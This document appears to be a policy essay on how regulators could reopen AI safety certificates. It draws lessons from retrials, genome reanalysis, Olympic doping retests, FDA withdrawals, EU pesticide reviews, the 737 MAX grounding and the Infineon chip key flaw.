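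In 1999, a jury convicted Neal Robbins of murdering his girlfriend's baby daughter after the medical examiner testified that someone had suffocated the child. The examiner later concluded that the cause of death was unknown, but the state's highest criminal court refused to reopen the case in 2011. In 2014, the court granted him a new trial on essentially the same facts because the new law was in force.

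Article 11.073 does not have the one-year limit that would defeat the claims of the clinics' patients in a civil court, so a prisoner can benefit from a method that took twenty years to develop. But the burden of proof is heavy. Texas Defender Service, which represents people facing execution, reported in 2024 that about a fifth of the 74 applications decided by then had succeeded. A successful applicant normally gets a new trial, not a declaration of innocence, and prosecutors may try the case again.

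A model's safety pass is more like an acquittal than a conviction, and American prosecutors generally cannot reopen an acquittal, however strong the new evidence. England has allowed retrials after acquittal for the most serious crimes since 2005. Prosecutors need new and compelling evidence and the Court of Appeal's permission, and they can apply only once. In 1996, a court acquitted Gary Dobson of murdering the teenager Stephen Lawrence. Forensic scientists later found a tiny spot of Lawrence's blood on a jacket the police had kept, and a jury convicted Dobson in 2012.

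The limit of one application protects people from being tried repeatedly. A certificate needs less protection than an acquittal, because withdrawing it doesn't send anyone to prison. Regulators could reasonably allow each challenger one attempt per tool, so that a competitor couldn't repeat a noisy test until it produced a false alarm.

### Genome data analysed again

Doctors sequence the genomes of patients with unexplained illnesses to look for a genetic cause, but often find none. The laboratory can keep the data and analyse it again when researchers have linked more genes to diseases or improved the software. Dai, Honda and colleagues (2022) combined 29 studies and found that reanalysis produced a diagnosis for about 10% of patients who had lacked one. In a European project, Laurie, Steyaert and colleagues (2025) systematically reanalysed data from 6,004 undiagnosed families and found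 the cause for 506 (8.4%).

Of the three fields, genetic testing is the most like inspecting AI models, because its data can be copied and reanalysed without being used up. A genetic test that finds no cause is also as inconclusive as a safety test that finds no problem. The rates in these studies do not transfer to AI, because every patient was already ill, whereas many certified models may have nothing wrong with them.

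New knowledge can also make an old result less alarming. Mersch, Brown and colleagues (2018) studied genetic tests for inherited cancer risk, which label some variants as uncertain. When the laboratory later reclassified such a variant, the new label was harmless or probably harmless about nine times in ten. The AI equivalent is a sound model that an older tool rejected.

Geneticists disagree about who must tell a patient when a test result changes. The laboratory may be the only one that knows, and a patient who is told might be able to prevent a cancer or stop a useless treatment. But a laboratory may have tested hundreds of thousands of people, many of whom have since moved or changed doctors, and nobody pays it to keep checking their results. Some patients would also rather not hear. In 2019 the American College of Medical Genetics and Genomics and the European Society of Human Genetics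 each said that laboratories, doctors and patients share responsibility for recontact, and neither endorsed an unlimited duty to recheck old results.

Developers of hosted models have a weaker excuse for not rechecking a model and reporting the result, because one analysis applies to every copy and they can reach all their customers. People who downloaded an open-weight model are harder to reach, like patients who moved away after a genetic test.

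### Which rules an AI regulator could borrow

| | Who keeps the evidence | Time limit | Who pays | What happens to the old result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olympic samples | ITA | 10 years to start a case | Mainly the IOC | Disqualification, and the medal may pass to another athlete |
| DNA tests in US federal cases | The government, while the defendant is in prison | Late requests need a good reason | The government, if the prisoner cannot | The conviction stands unless a court overturns it |
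| Texas Article 11.073 | No storage rule of its own | None fixed | Usually the prisoner's side | Normally a new trial |
| Genome data | The laboratory or hospital | As long as the data survives | A patient, insurer, hospital or research grant | A corrected report |

The Olympics have the strongest arrangement for custody and funding, because athletes neither hold their samples nor pay for retests. Before the Tokyo Games, the IOC set aside up to $5 million to store samples from the preceding months for up to ten years. Genome reanalysis has no such budget, so many patients get a second analysis only if a doctor asks for one or a research project includes them.

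The Olympic timetable would suit AI poorly, however. Stored urine is scarce and each test uses some of it, so the IOC prefers to wait for new methods and to keep some samples until near the deadline. Testing an AI model doesn't use it up, so evaluators have no reason to put off testing until a better tool arrives. The IOC can also tolerate delay because a stored sample harms nobody, whereas a deployed model may go on doing harm, as a wrongful conviction does while the prisoner stays in prison. If the flaw in the clinics' model delays 40 emergencies a year, the average Olympic delay of 6.8 years would mean about 270 delayed emergencies before anyone announced the problem.

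An AI regulator also doesn't need to prove that anyone cheated. Stripping a medal is a punishment, which justifies waiting for every appeal, but restricting a flawed model protects its users even if the developer did nothing wrong. The Olympic authorities already act faster when a case affects future competitions. They provisionally suspend athletes after a positive retest, and the ITA began the Rio programme with athletes who were still competing so that it could finish with them before the Paris Games. Regulators could similarly retest models in service before retired ones.

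## How approvals of drugs, pesticides, aircraft and chips have been reopened

Regulators of drugs, pesticides, aircraft and security chips have to reconsider products that people are still using, as an AI regulator would, whereas Olympic testers look back at events that are over. These regulators usually have the power to reopen an approval, but they have taken anywhere from nine days to more than a decade to use it.

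### Drugs approved on early evidence

In 1992 the FDA created a route for approving drugs for serious conditions before anyone had shown that patients lived longer or felt better. This route, called accelerated approval, relies on an earlier sign, such as a shrinking tumour, that is reasonably likely to predict such a benefit. The company must then run a confirmatory trial to test whether the benefit is real.

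FDA's *Expedited Program for Serious Conditions* (2024) lists four grounds for quickly withdrawing an accelerated approval. The FDA can act if the company did not pursue the confirmatory trial diligently, if the trial failed to confirm the benefit, if other evidence means that the drug is "not shown to be safe or effective", or if the company promoted the drug misleadingly. The FDA therefore has to show only that the evidence no longer supports the drug, not that the drug is useless or dangerous.

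Patients gain from getting good drugs early. *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs* estimates that accelerated approval gave about 179,000 patients on Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for older Americans, earlier access to cancer drugs between 2012 and 2020. Together they gained about 76,000 years of life, at an extra cost to Medicare of $20.1 billion. About 80% of this use was for conditions for which the FDA later gave the drug regular approval.

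### Twelve years of Makena

Makena was a weekly injection for pregnant women who had already had a premature baby. The FDA approved it in February 2011 because women who received it in a trial were less likely to give birth early. The trial had not shown that their babies were healthier. The confirmatory trial, which ended in 2018, was nearly four times as large and found no benefit of either kind. The results come from FDA's *Presentation by the Center for Drug Evaluation and Research (CDER)*:

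| | First trial, Makena | First trial, placebo | Second trial, Makena | Second trial, placebo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birth before 37 weeks | 37% | 55% | 23% | 22% |
| Birth before 35 weeks | 21% | 31% | 11% | 12% |
| Newborn died or had a serious complication | 11.9% | 17.2% | 5.4% | 5.2% |

In October 2019 the FDA's outside advisers voted 16 to 0 that the second trial had failed to confirm the benefit. The agency's drug centre took another year to propose withdrawal. The manufacturer, AMAG Pharmaceuticals, requested a hearing nine days later, but the FDA took ten months to grant it and 14 more to hold it. *Presiding Officer's Written Report Summarizing Public Hearing* (Witten, 2023) describes disputes over documents and long preparations to choose the advisers and draft their questions. The withdrawal took effect on 6 April 2023, three and a half years after the advisers' first vote (US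 Indian Health Service [IHS], 2023).

Covis, which had bought AMAG after the request for a hearing, argued that the second trial had enrolled women at lower risk. It asked to keep selling Makena to a high-risk group while it ran a third trial. Its evidence for that group came from 87 of the second trial's 1,708 women, and the drug centre expected another trial to take more than ten years. The advisers voted 14 to 1 against leaving the drug on sale. Several said that nobody knew whether Makena worked, and under the FDA's rule that uncertainty counted against the company. One had abstained from an earlier vote because nobody had shown the drug to be ineffective.

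The hearing also showed how an approval can obstruct the research that would test it. The patients' representative said that if Makena were on the market, she would find a way to get it instead of joining a trial in which she might receive a placebo. Most advisers thought a new trial would be easier to run if Makena were withdrawn.

According to Covis, doctors' use of the treatment fell by 45% between the second trial's publication and the hearing, before the FDA had made its decision. Publishing a bad result can therefore protect many people before a regulator acts, though here more than half of the use continued. FDA's *Final Decision on Withdrawal of MAKENA (Hydroxyprogesterone Caproate)* (2023) also covers eight applications for generic versions. An AI regulator could similarly make one decision cover every deployment of a flawed model, instead of contesting each case separately.

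### A faster procedure

In December 2022 Congress gave the FDA more control over accelerated approvals. The agency can now require a confirmatory trial to be under way before it grants one, and companies must report on the trial about every 180 days. A company facing withdrawal gets an explanation and a meeting with the FDA's head or a delegate, and it can appeal in writing. It can also ask for an advisory committee if none has considered the matter. The public can comment, and the FDA expects 30 days to be enough.

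Kaltenboeck, Ollendorf and Emond (2026) found in *Strengthening the FDA's Accelerated Approval Pathway* that companies have formally contested a withdrawal only three times. The FDA took 11 months from proposal to withdrawal for Avastin as a breast cancer treatment, 30 months for Makena and, under the new procedure, seven months for the blood cancer drug Pepaxto. But the FDA had warned that Pepaxto might shorten patients' lives in July 2021, two years before it proposed withdrawal, so 31 months passed between the warning and the withdrawal. The manufacturer stopped selling the drug in the United States during that time, which limited the harm.

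Most companies give up an approval without contesting the decision once the FDA asks. *Predictors of withdrawal of anticancer drug indications granted accelerated approval* (Tibau, Scheffer Cliff and colleagues, 2025) followed 167 accelerated approvals of cancer drugs from 1992 to 2022. By August 2024, 102 had become regular approvals, 31 had been withdrawn and 34 were still pending. Withdrawal took a median of 3.8 years if the confirmatory trial was under way at approval, and 7.3 years if it was not. The groups are small, but the difference supports requiring the next test to begin before the regulator issues the certificate. Nine of the 31 withdrawals happened because the company had not produced confirmatory data.

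The FDA does not always require proof of benefit before it converts a provisional approval into a regular one. Of 46 provisional cancer approvals from 2013 to 2017, 63% became regular approvals, although only 43% had shown a clinical benefit in confirmatory trials, according to the AACR (2024), an association of cancer researchers. RAPS (2024), a professional body for regulatory specialists, reports that seven of the 46 were still undecided after 6.3 years. A provisional approval can thus become permanent because the regulator lowers the standard or never decides.

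Acting abruptly causes trouble too. Kaltenboeck and colleagues describe how the FDA responded to deaths among children who had received Elevidys, a gene therapy for a muscle-wasting disease. The agency bypassed its published withdrawal procedure and demanded that the manufacturer stop shipments. After patients and parents protested, it let treatment resume for patients who could still walk.

Of the 133 cancer approvals that the FDA had settled, 23% ended in withdrawal. An AI regulator can't use that figure as a forecast, because the FDA had knowingly approved these drugs on incomplete evidence. A drug company also knows from the start which confirmatory trial could lead to withdrawal, whereas an AI developer can't know which inspection tools will exist in three years. The AI equivalent of that trial would therefore have to be a commitment to inspect the model with whatever validated tools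 exist by a set date.

### Pesticide approvals that outlast their expiry dates

The EU approves the active substance in a pesticide for up to ten years at first and usually for up to 15 on renewal. For each renewal, Regulation 1107/2009 requires the manufacturer to apply three years before the approval expires and to show that the substance is safe in the light of current science.

Article 21 of the regulation also lets the European Commission review an approval at any time because of new scientific knowledge. The EU's General Court held in 2018 that the burden of proof then shifts to the Commission, which must show that the substance no longer meets the conditions for approval. The manufacturer Bayer had brought the case over neonicotinoid insecticides, and the Commission won because new evidence had given it enough reason for concern.

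The evidence that neonicotinoid insecticides harm bees took years to accumulate. In 2008 dust from seeds coated with one neonicotinoid poisoned thousands of bee colonies in south-west Germany, and the EU tightened the rules for coating seeds in 2010. In March 2012 two studies reported that doses too small to kill bees could stop honeybees from finding their way home and bumblebee colonies from producing queens. The approval tests had concentrated on whether bees died soon after exposure. The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) reported on the wider risks in January 2013, and in May the European Commission restricted three of the insecticides. It banned all their outdoor uses in 2018.

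The Commission acted 14 months after the studies but five years after the mass poisoning. Scientists had learned to test the same insecticides for subtler harm. An AI regulator would face a similar choice if a new tool revealed a kind of misbehaviour that the original tests had not measured.

Expiry dates have worked less well, because reviewers cannot keep up. If a review is late for reasons beyond the manufacturer's control, Article 17 requires the EU to extend the approval until the review is done. The EU approved the herbicide flufenacet from 2004 to the end of 2013, then extended the approval repeatedly. In 2024 EFSA concluded that flufenacet disrupts hormones, and in 2025 the EU refused to renew it, more than 11 years after the original expiry date. The reversal partly reflects a change of standard, since the EU adopted its current criteria for hormone disruption only in 2018.

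The same thing could happen to AI certificates. If a regulator supervises *m* models and can complete *c* renewals a year, certificates will last about *m*/*c* years on average, even if the printed term is shorter. With 200 models and 60 renewals a year, a two-year certificate would last three years and four months, and about 80 models would be overdue at any time. Shortening the term to one year would raise the number overdue to 140 without speeding up the reviews.

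In February 2025 the EU's General Court ruled that the Commission may not extend pesticide approvals automatically. It must examine each case and consider whether the manufacturer contributed to the delay in the review. Ten months later the Commission proposed giving most active substances approvals without an end date and reassessing those that new evidence called into question. Some of the more hazardous substances would keep their expiry dates. The proposal would free reviewers from routine work but remove the main occasion on which a manufacturer has to prove that an old substance is still safe.

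### New conditions for aircraft already in service

Aviation regulators seldom need to withdraw an aircraft's approval. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), for example, can instead issue an airworthiness directive, a legally binding order to inspect or repair an aircraft or change how it is operated. To issue one, it must find that an unsafe condition exists and is likely to exist or develop in other aircraft of the same design. As under the nuclear backfit rule, the regulator has to justify the order, but in an emergency it can act without first inviting comments. The FAA issues hundreds of directives a year, and most require only an inspection or a repair by a deadline.

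The FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017. The design included software called MCAS, which could push the aircraft's nose down in response to a single faulty sensor. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would quickly recognise the problem and correct it. On 29 October 2018 a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia, killing all 189 people on board.

Nine days later the FAA issued an emergency directive that required airlines to add instructions for pilots to the flight manual but did not change the software. In December the FAA estimated in an internal analysis, later published by a U.S. House committee, that the uncorrected design could cause about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software.

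On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed, killing all 157 people on board. China grounded the aircraft the next day and the EU's regulator the day after, both as a precaution. The FAA at first said it had no basis for grounding the aircraft, but did so on 13 March, after satellite data and evidence from the crash site linked the accident to an earlier 737 MAX crash.

The FAA lifted the grounding in November 2020, after 20 months, and issued a directive that set conditions for every aircraft's return. MCAS had to compare two sensors and could activate only once for each event. Airlines also had to change some wiring, test the sensors, update the manual and fly each aircraft without passengers before using it again. Pilots needed new training. The type certificate remained in force throughout the grounding.

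In November 2018 the FAA had the power it needed but didn't use enough of it. It acted within days, but it made the same mistake as the original certifiers by assuming that pilots would respond correctly. An AI regulator could repeat this mistake by responding to a dangerous flaw with a warning to users. If the regulator's first measure relies on people noticing the flaw in time, it should test whether they do.

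### Certified chips that made weak keys

In early 2017, researchers led by a group at Masaryk University in the Czech Republic discovered a flaw in security chips made by the German company Infineon. The flaw was in the software that created keys for RSA, a widely used form of encryption, and had been there since at least 2012. Evaluators had given the chips a high rating under Common Criteria, an international certification scheme.

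An RSA key depends on two large secret prime numbers. Their product *N* is public, and the key is safe only as long as nobody can work out the primes from it. To save time, Infineon's software chose only primes of the form

*p* = *k* × *M* + (65537^*a* mod *M*),

where *k* and *a* are whole numbers that the chip picks at random, "mod *M*" means the remainder after division by *M*, and *M* is the product of the smallest primes (the first 126 of them for a common key length of 2,048 bits). *M* is almost as large as *p*, which leaves little room for *k* to vary. An attacker therefore has far fewer primes to search through than with a properly random key. The researchers estimated that breaking one 2,048-bit key would take $20,000 to $40,000 of rented computing time.

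The pattern also made weak keys easy to recognise. Dividing a weak key's *N* by *M* leaves a remainder that matches a power of 65537, which almost never happens by chance. Anyone could check a public key for this in a fraction of a second without breaking it. No current tool for inspecting AI models comes close to this combination of speed and reliability.

The researchers told Infineon about the problem in February 2017. Estonia learned of it only on 30 August, when the researchers contacted its authorities. Estonian citizens use identity cards with these chips to sign contracts, collect prescriptions and vote online. Six days later, the government told the public that about 750,000 cards were affected. It also closed the public directory of card keys, because an attacker would need a card's public key.

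Estonia kept the cards in use at first and held local elections in October with online voting, while engineers prepared an update that used a different kind of cryptography already available on the chip. On 3 November the government suspended the digital certificates on all affected cards that people had not yet updated. It knew of no case of anyone exploiting the flaw, but the researchers had now published their method. Cardholders could install new certificates from home or at a service point, and most never needed a new card. By the end of March 2018, about half a million cards had the new certificates.

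Estonia suspended the certificates about nine weeks after it heard of the flaw. The earlier delay of nearly seven months shows why a duty to report a flaw should include telling the people who rely on the certified product. Estonia's police later sued the card manufacturer, Gemalto, for failing to warn them, and the parties settled for €2.2 million in 2021.

In 2024 Thomas Roche of the French security company NinjaLab found a different weakness in Infineon's cryptographic library, one that had gone unnoticed for 14 years and through about 80 evaluations at the highest Common Criteria levels. Repeated review does little to reveal a flaw if no reviewer thinks of the right attack. The EU's new version of the scheme, in use since February 2025, limits certificates to five years and requires holders to analyse newly discovered vulnerabilities and report on their impact, so a new attack can prompt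 a review before the certificate expires.

### Weaknesses in cryptography found by AI

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that researchers at each company, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and "have always existed". A better tool, in this case AI, overturned a long-standing verdict on something that had not changed.

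The companies did not name the algorithms or disclose their methods. They do not consider the weaknesses an immediate threat to the public, and they say the findings do not affect the newer US standards designed to resist quantum computers. Both had planned to move their own systems to those standards over several years, but will now finish by mid-2027, and sooner for critical systems.

The companies reported the weaknesses to the US government, which then called for a faster move to the new standards. Outsiders cannot calculate how long this took, because the companies have also withheld the exact dates of the discoveries. No certificate expired, and the statement mentions no legal duty that prompted the disclosure.

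The secrecy is sensible, but it conflicts with the trigger proposed earlier for reopening AI certificates, which requires a tool with published error rates that another team has reproduced. Publishing a method that gets a model to design weapons or attack networks could help the people most likely to misuse it. A regulator therefore needs a way to receive such findings confidentially and a second team with permission to reproduce them.

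According to the statement, cryptographic systems "earn trust by surviving repeated attempts to break them". The cryptography turned out to be weak even after years of such attempts, and AI models have had far fewer. A flaw is easier to confirm in cryptography than in an AI model, though, because a successful attack recovers a secret or forges a signature.

### Expiry dates, event triggers and standing powers

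| Case | What prompted action | Who had to prove what | From first doubt to action | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makena | A required trial failed | The FDA, that the benefit was unconfirmed | 3.5 years from the advisers' vote | Withdrawal, including generics |
| Neonicotinoids | New studies of bees | The Commission, that the substances no longer met the conditions | 5 years from the mass poisoning, 14 months from the studies | Restriction, then an outdoor ban |
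| Flufenacet | The approval was due to expire | The manufacturer, that the substance was still safe | Over 11 years from the first expiry date | No renewal |
| Boeing 737 MAX | Two crashes | The FAA, that the design was unsafe | 9 days to a directive, 4.5 months to a grounding | Return with changes after 20 months |
| Estonian identity cards | Researchers found an attack | The state did not wait for proof of misuse | 9 months from the report to Infineon, 9 weeks from the warning to Estonia | New certificates on the same cards |
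| Internet cryptography | AI models found weaknesses | No formal proceeding | Not disclosed | Faster move to newer standards |

An expiry date should lead regulators to review even products that nobody has complained about. This failed with flufenacet, whose approval was extended because the review was late. But if approvals lapsed whenever the regulator was late, companies and their customers would suffer for its lack of staff.

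Event triggers produced the fastest responses, but the event may be a disaster, and somebody has to recognise it. A crash is hard to miss, but a chatbot that gives slightly worse medical advice to some patients might harm more people without anyone connecting the cases, so scheduled tests are more important for AI than for aircraft. The confirmatory drug trial is the best model among these cases because the regulator requires a test in advance instead of waiting for an accident.

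A standing power to reopen approvals lets a regulator act on any kind of evidence, but officials have to decide to use it, and they don't have to explain why they haven't. The Commission and the FAA could both have done more at the first sign of trouble. A rule could require regulators to publish a decision within 60 days of a validated finding, even if they decide to leave the certificate unchanged.

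The speed of the response also depended on what people could use instead. Estonia's chips already supported another form of cryptography, and the internet has replacement standards. Airlines had no quick substitute for hundreds of grounded aircraft. Developers of hosted AI models are often closer to Estonia's position, because they can restore an earlier version or add a safeguard remotely. They should prepare and test these fallbacks before certification, since a regulator will hesitate to suspend a model that hospitals cannot do without.

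### What the outcomes mean for AI certificates

Aviation provides the best support for certificates that regulators can revise. Airlines buy aircraft that cost tens of millions of dollars even though the FAA may change the conditions of use at any time. They accept this because most directives are limited and allow time to comply. This weakens the argument that nobody will invest in a product without a final approval. Drug approvals also support revisable certificates. Many of the 31 withdrawn cancer approvals might still be in force if a second test had not been required. Companies continue to use the accelerated approval programme, with 12 new approvals in 2025 by early December, according to FDA's *Accelerated Approval Council Activities Report CY 2025*.

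Sceptics can point to flufenacet and Makena, where the power to reopen an approval falsely reassured the public for years. A certificate that seems to expire but never does may be worse than one issued with no end date, because customers will assume the product was checked recently. The Elevidys case supports their other complaint, that regulators under pressure can act first and reconsider later, leaving patients unsure whether they can continue treatment.

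These failures count more against badly designed review than against review itself. A permanent approval would not have made Makena safer. But they show that a legislature should not create expiring AI certificates without paying for enough evaluators to renew them. If it can afford only 60 reviews a year for 200 models, it should keep fixed terms for the most important models and review the rest only when an event triggers it.

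The law also has to settle what happens when a review is late. A regulator could let existing customers keep using the model for a limited time while barring the developer from selling it to new ones. The clinics would not lose their message-sorting system because of a backlog, and the developer would have a reason to submit its evidence early. To keep customers informed, the regulator should publish a list of certificates that are overdue for review.
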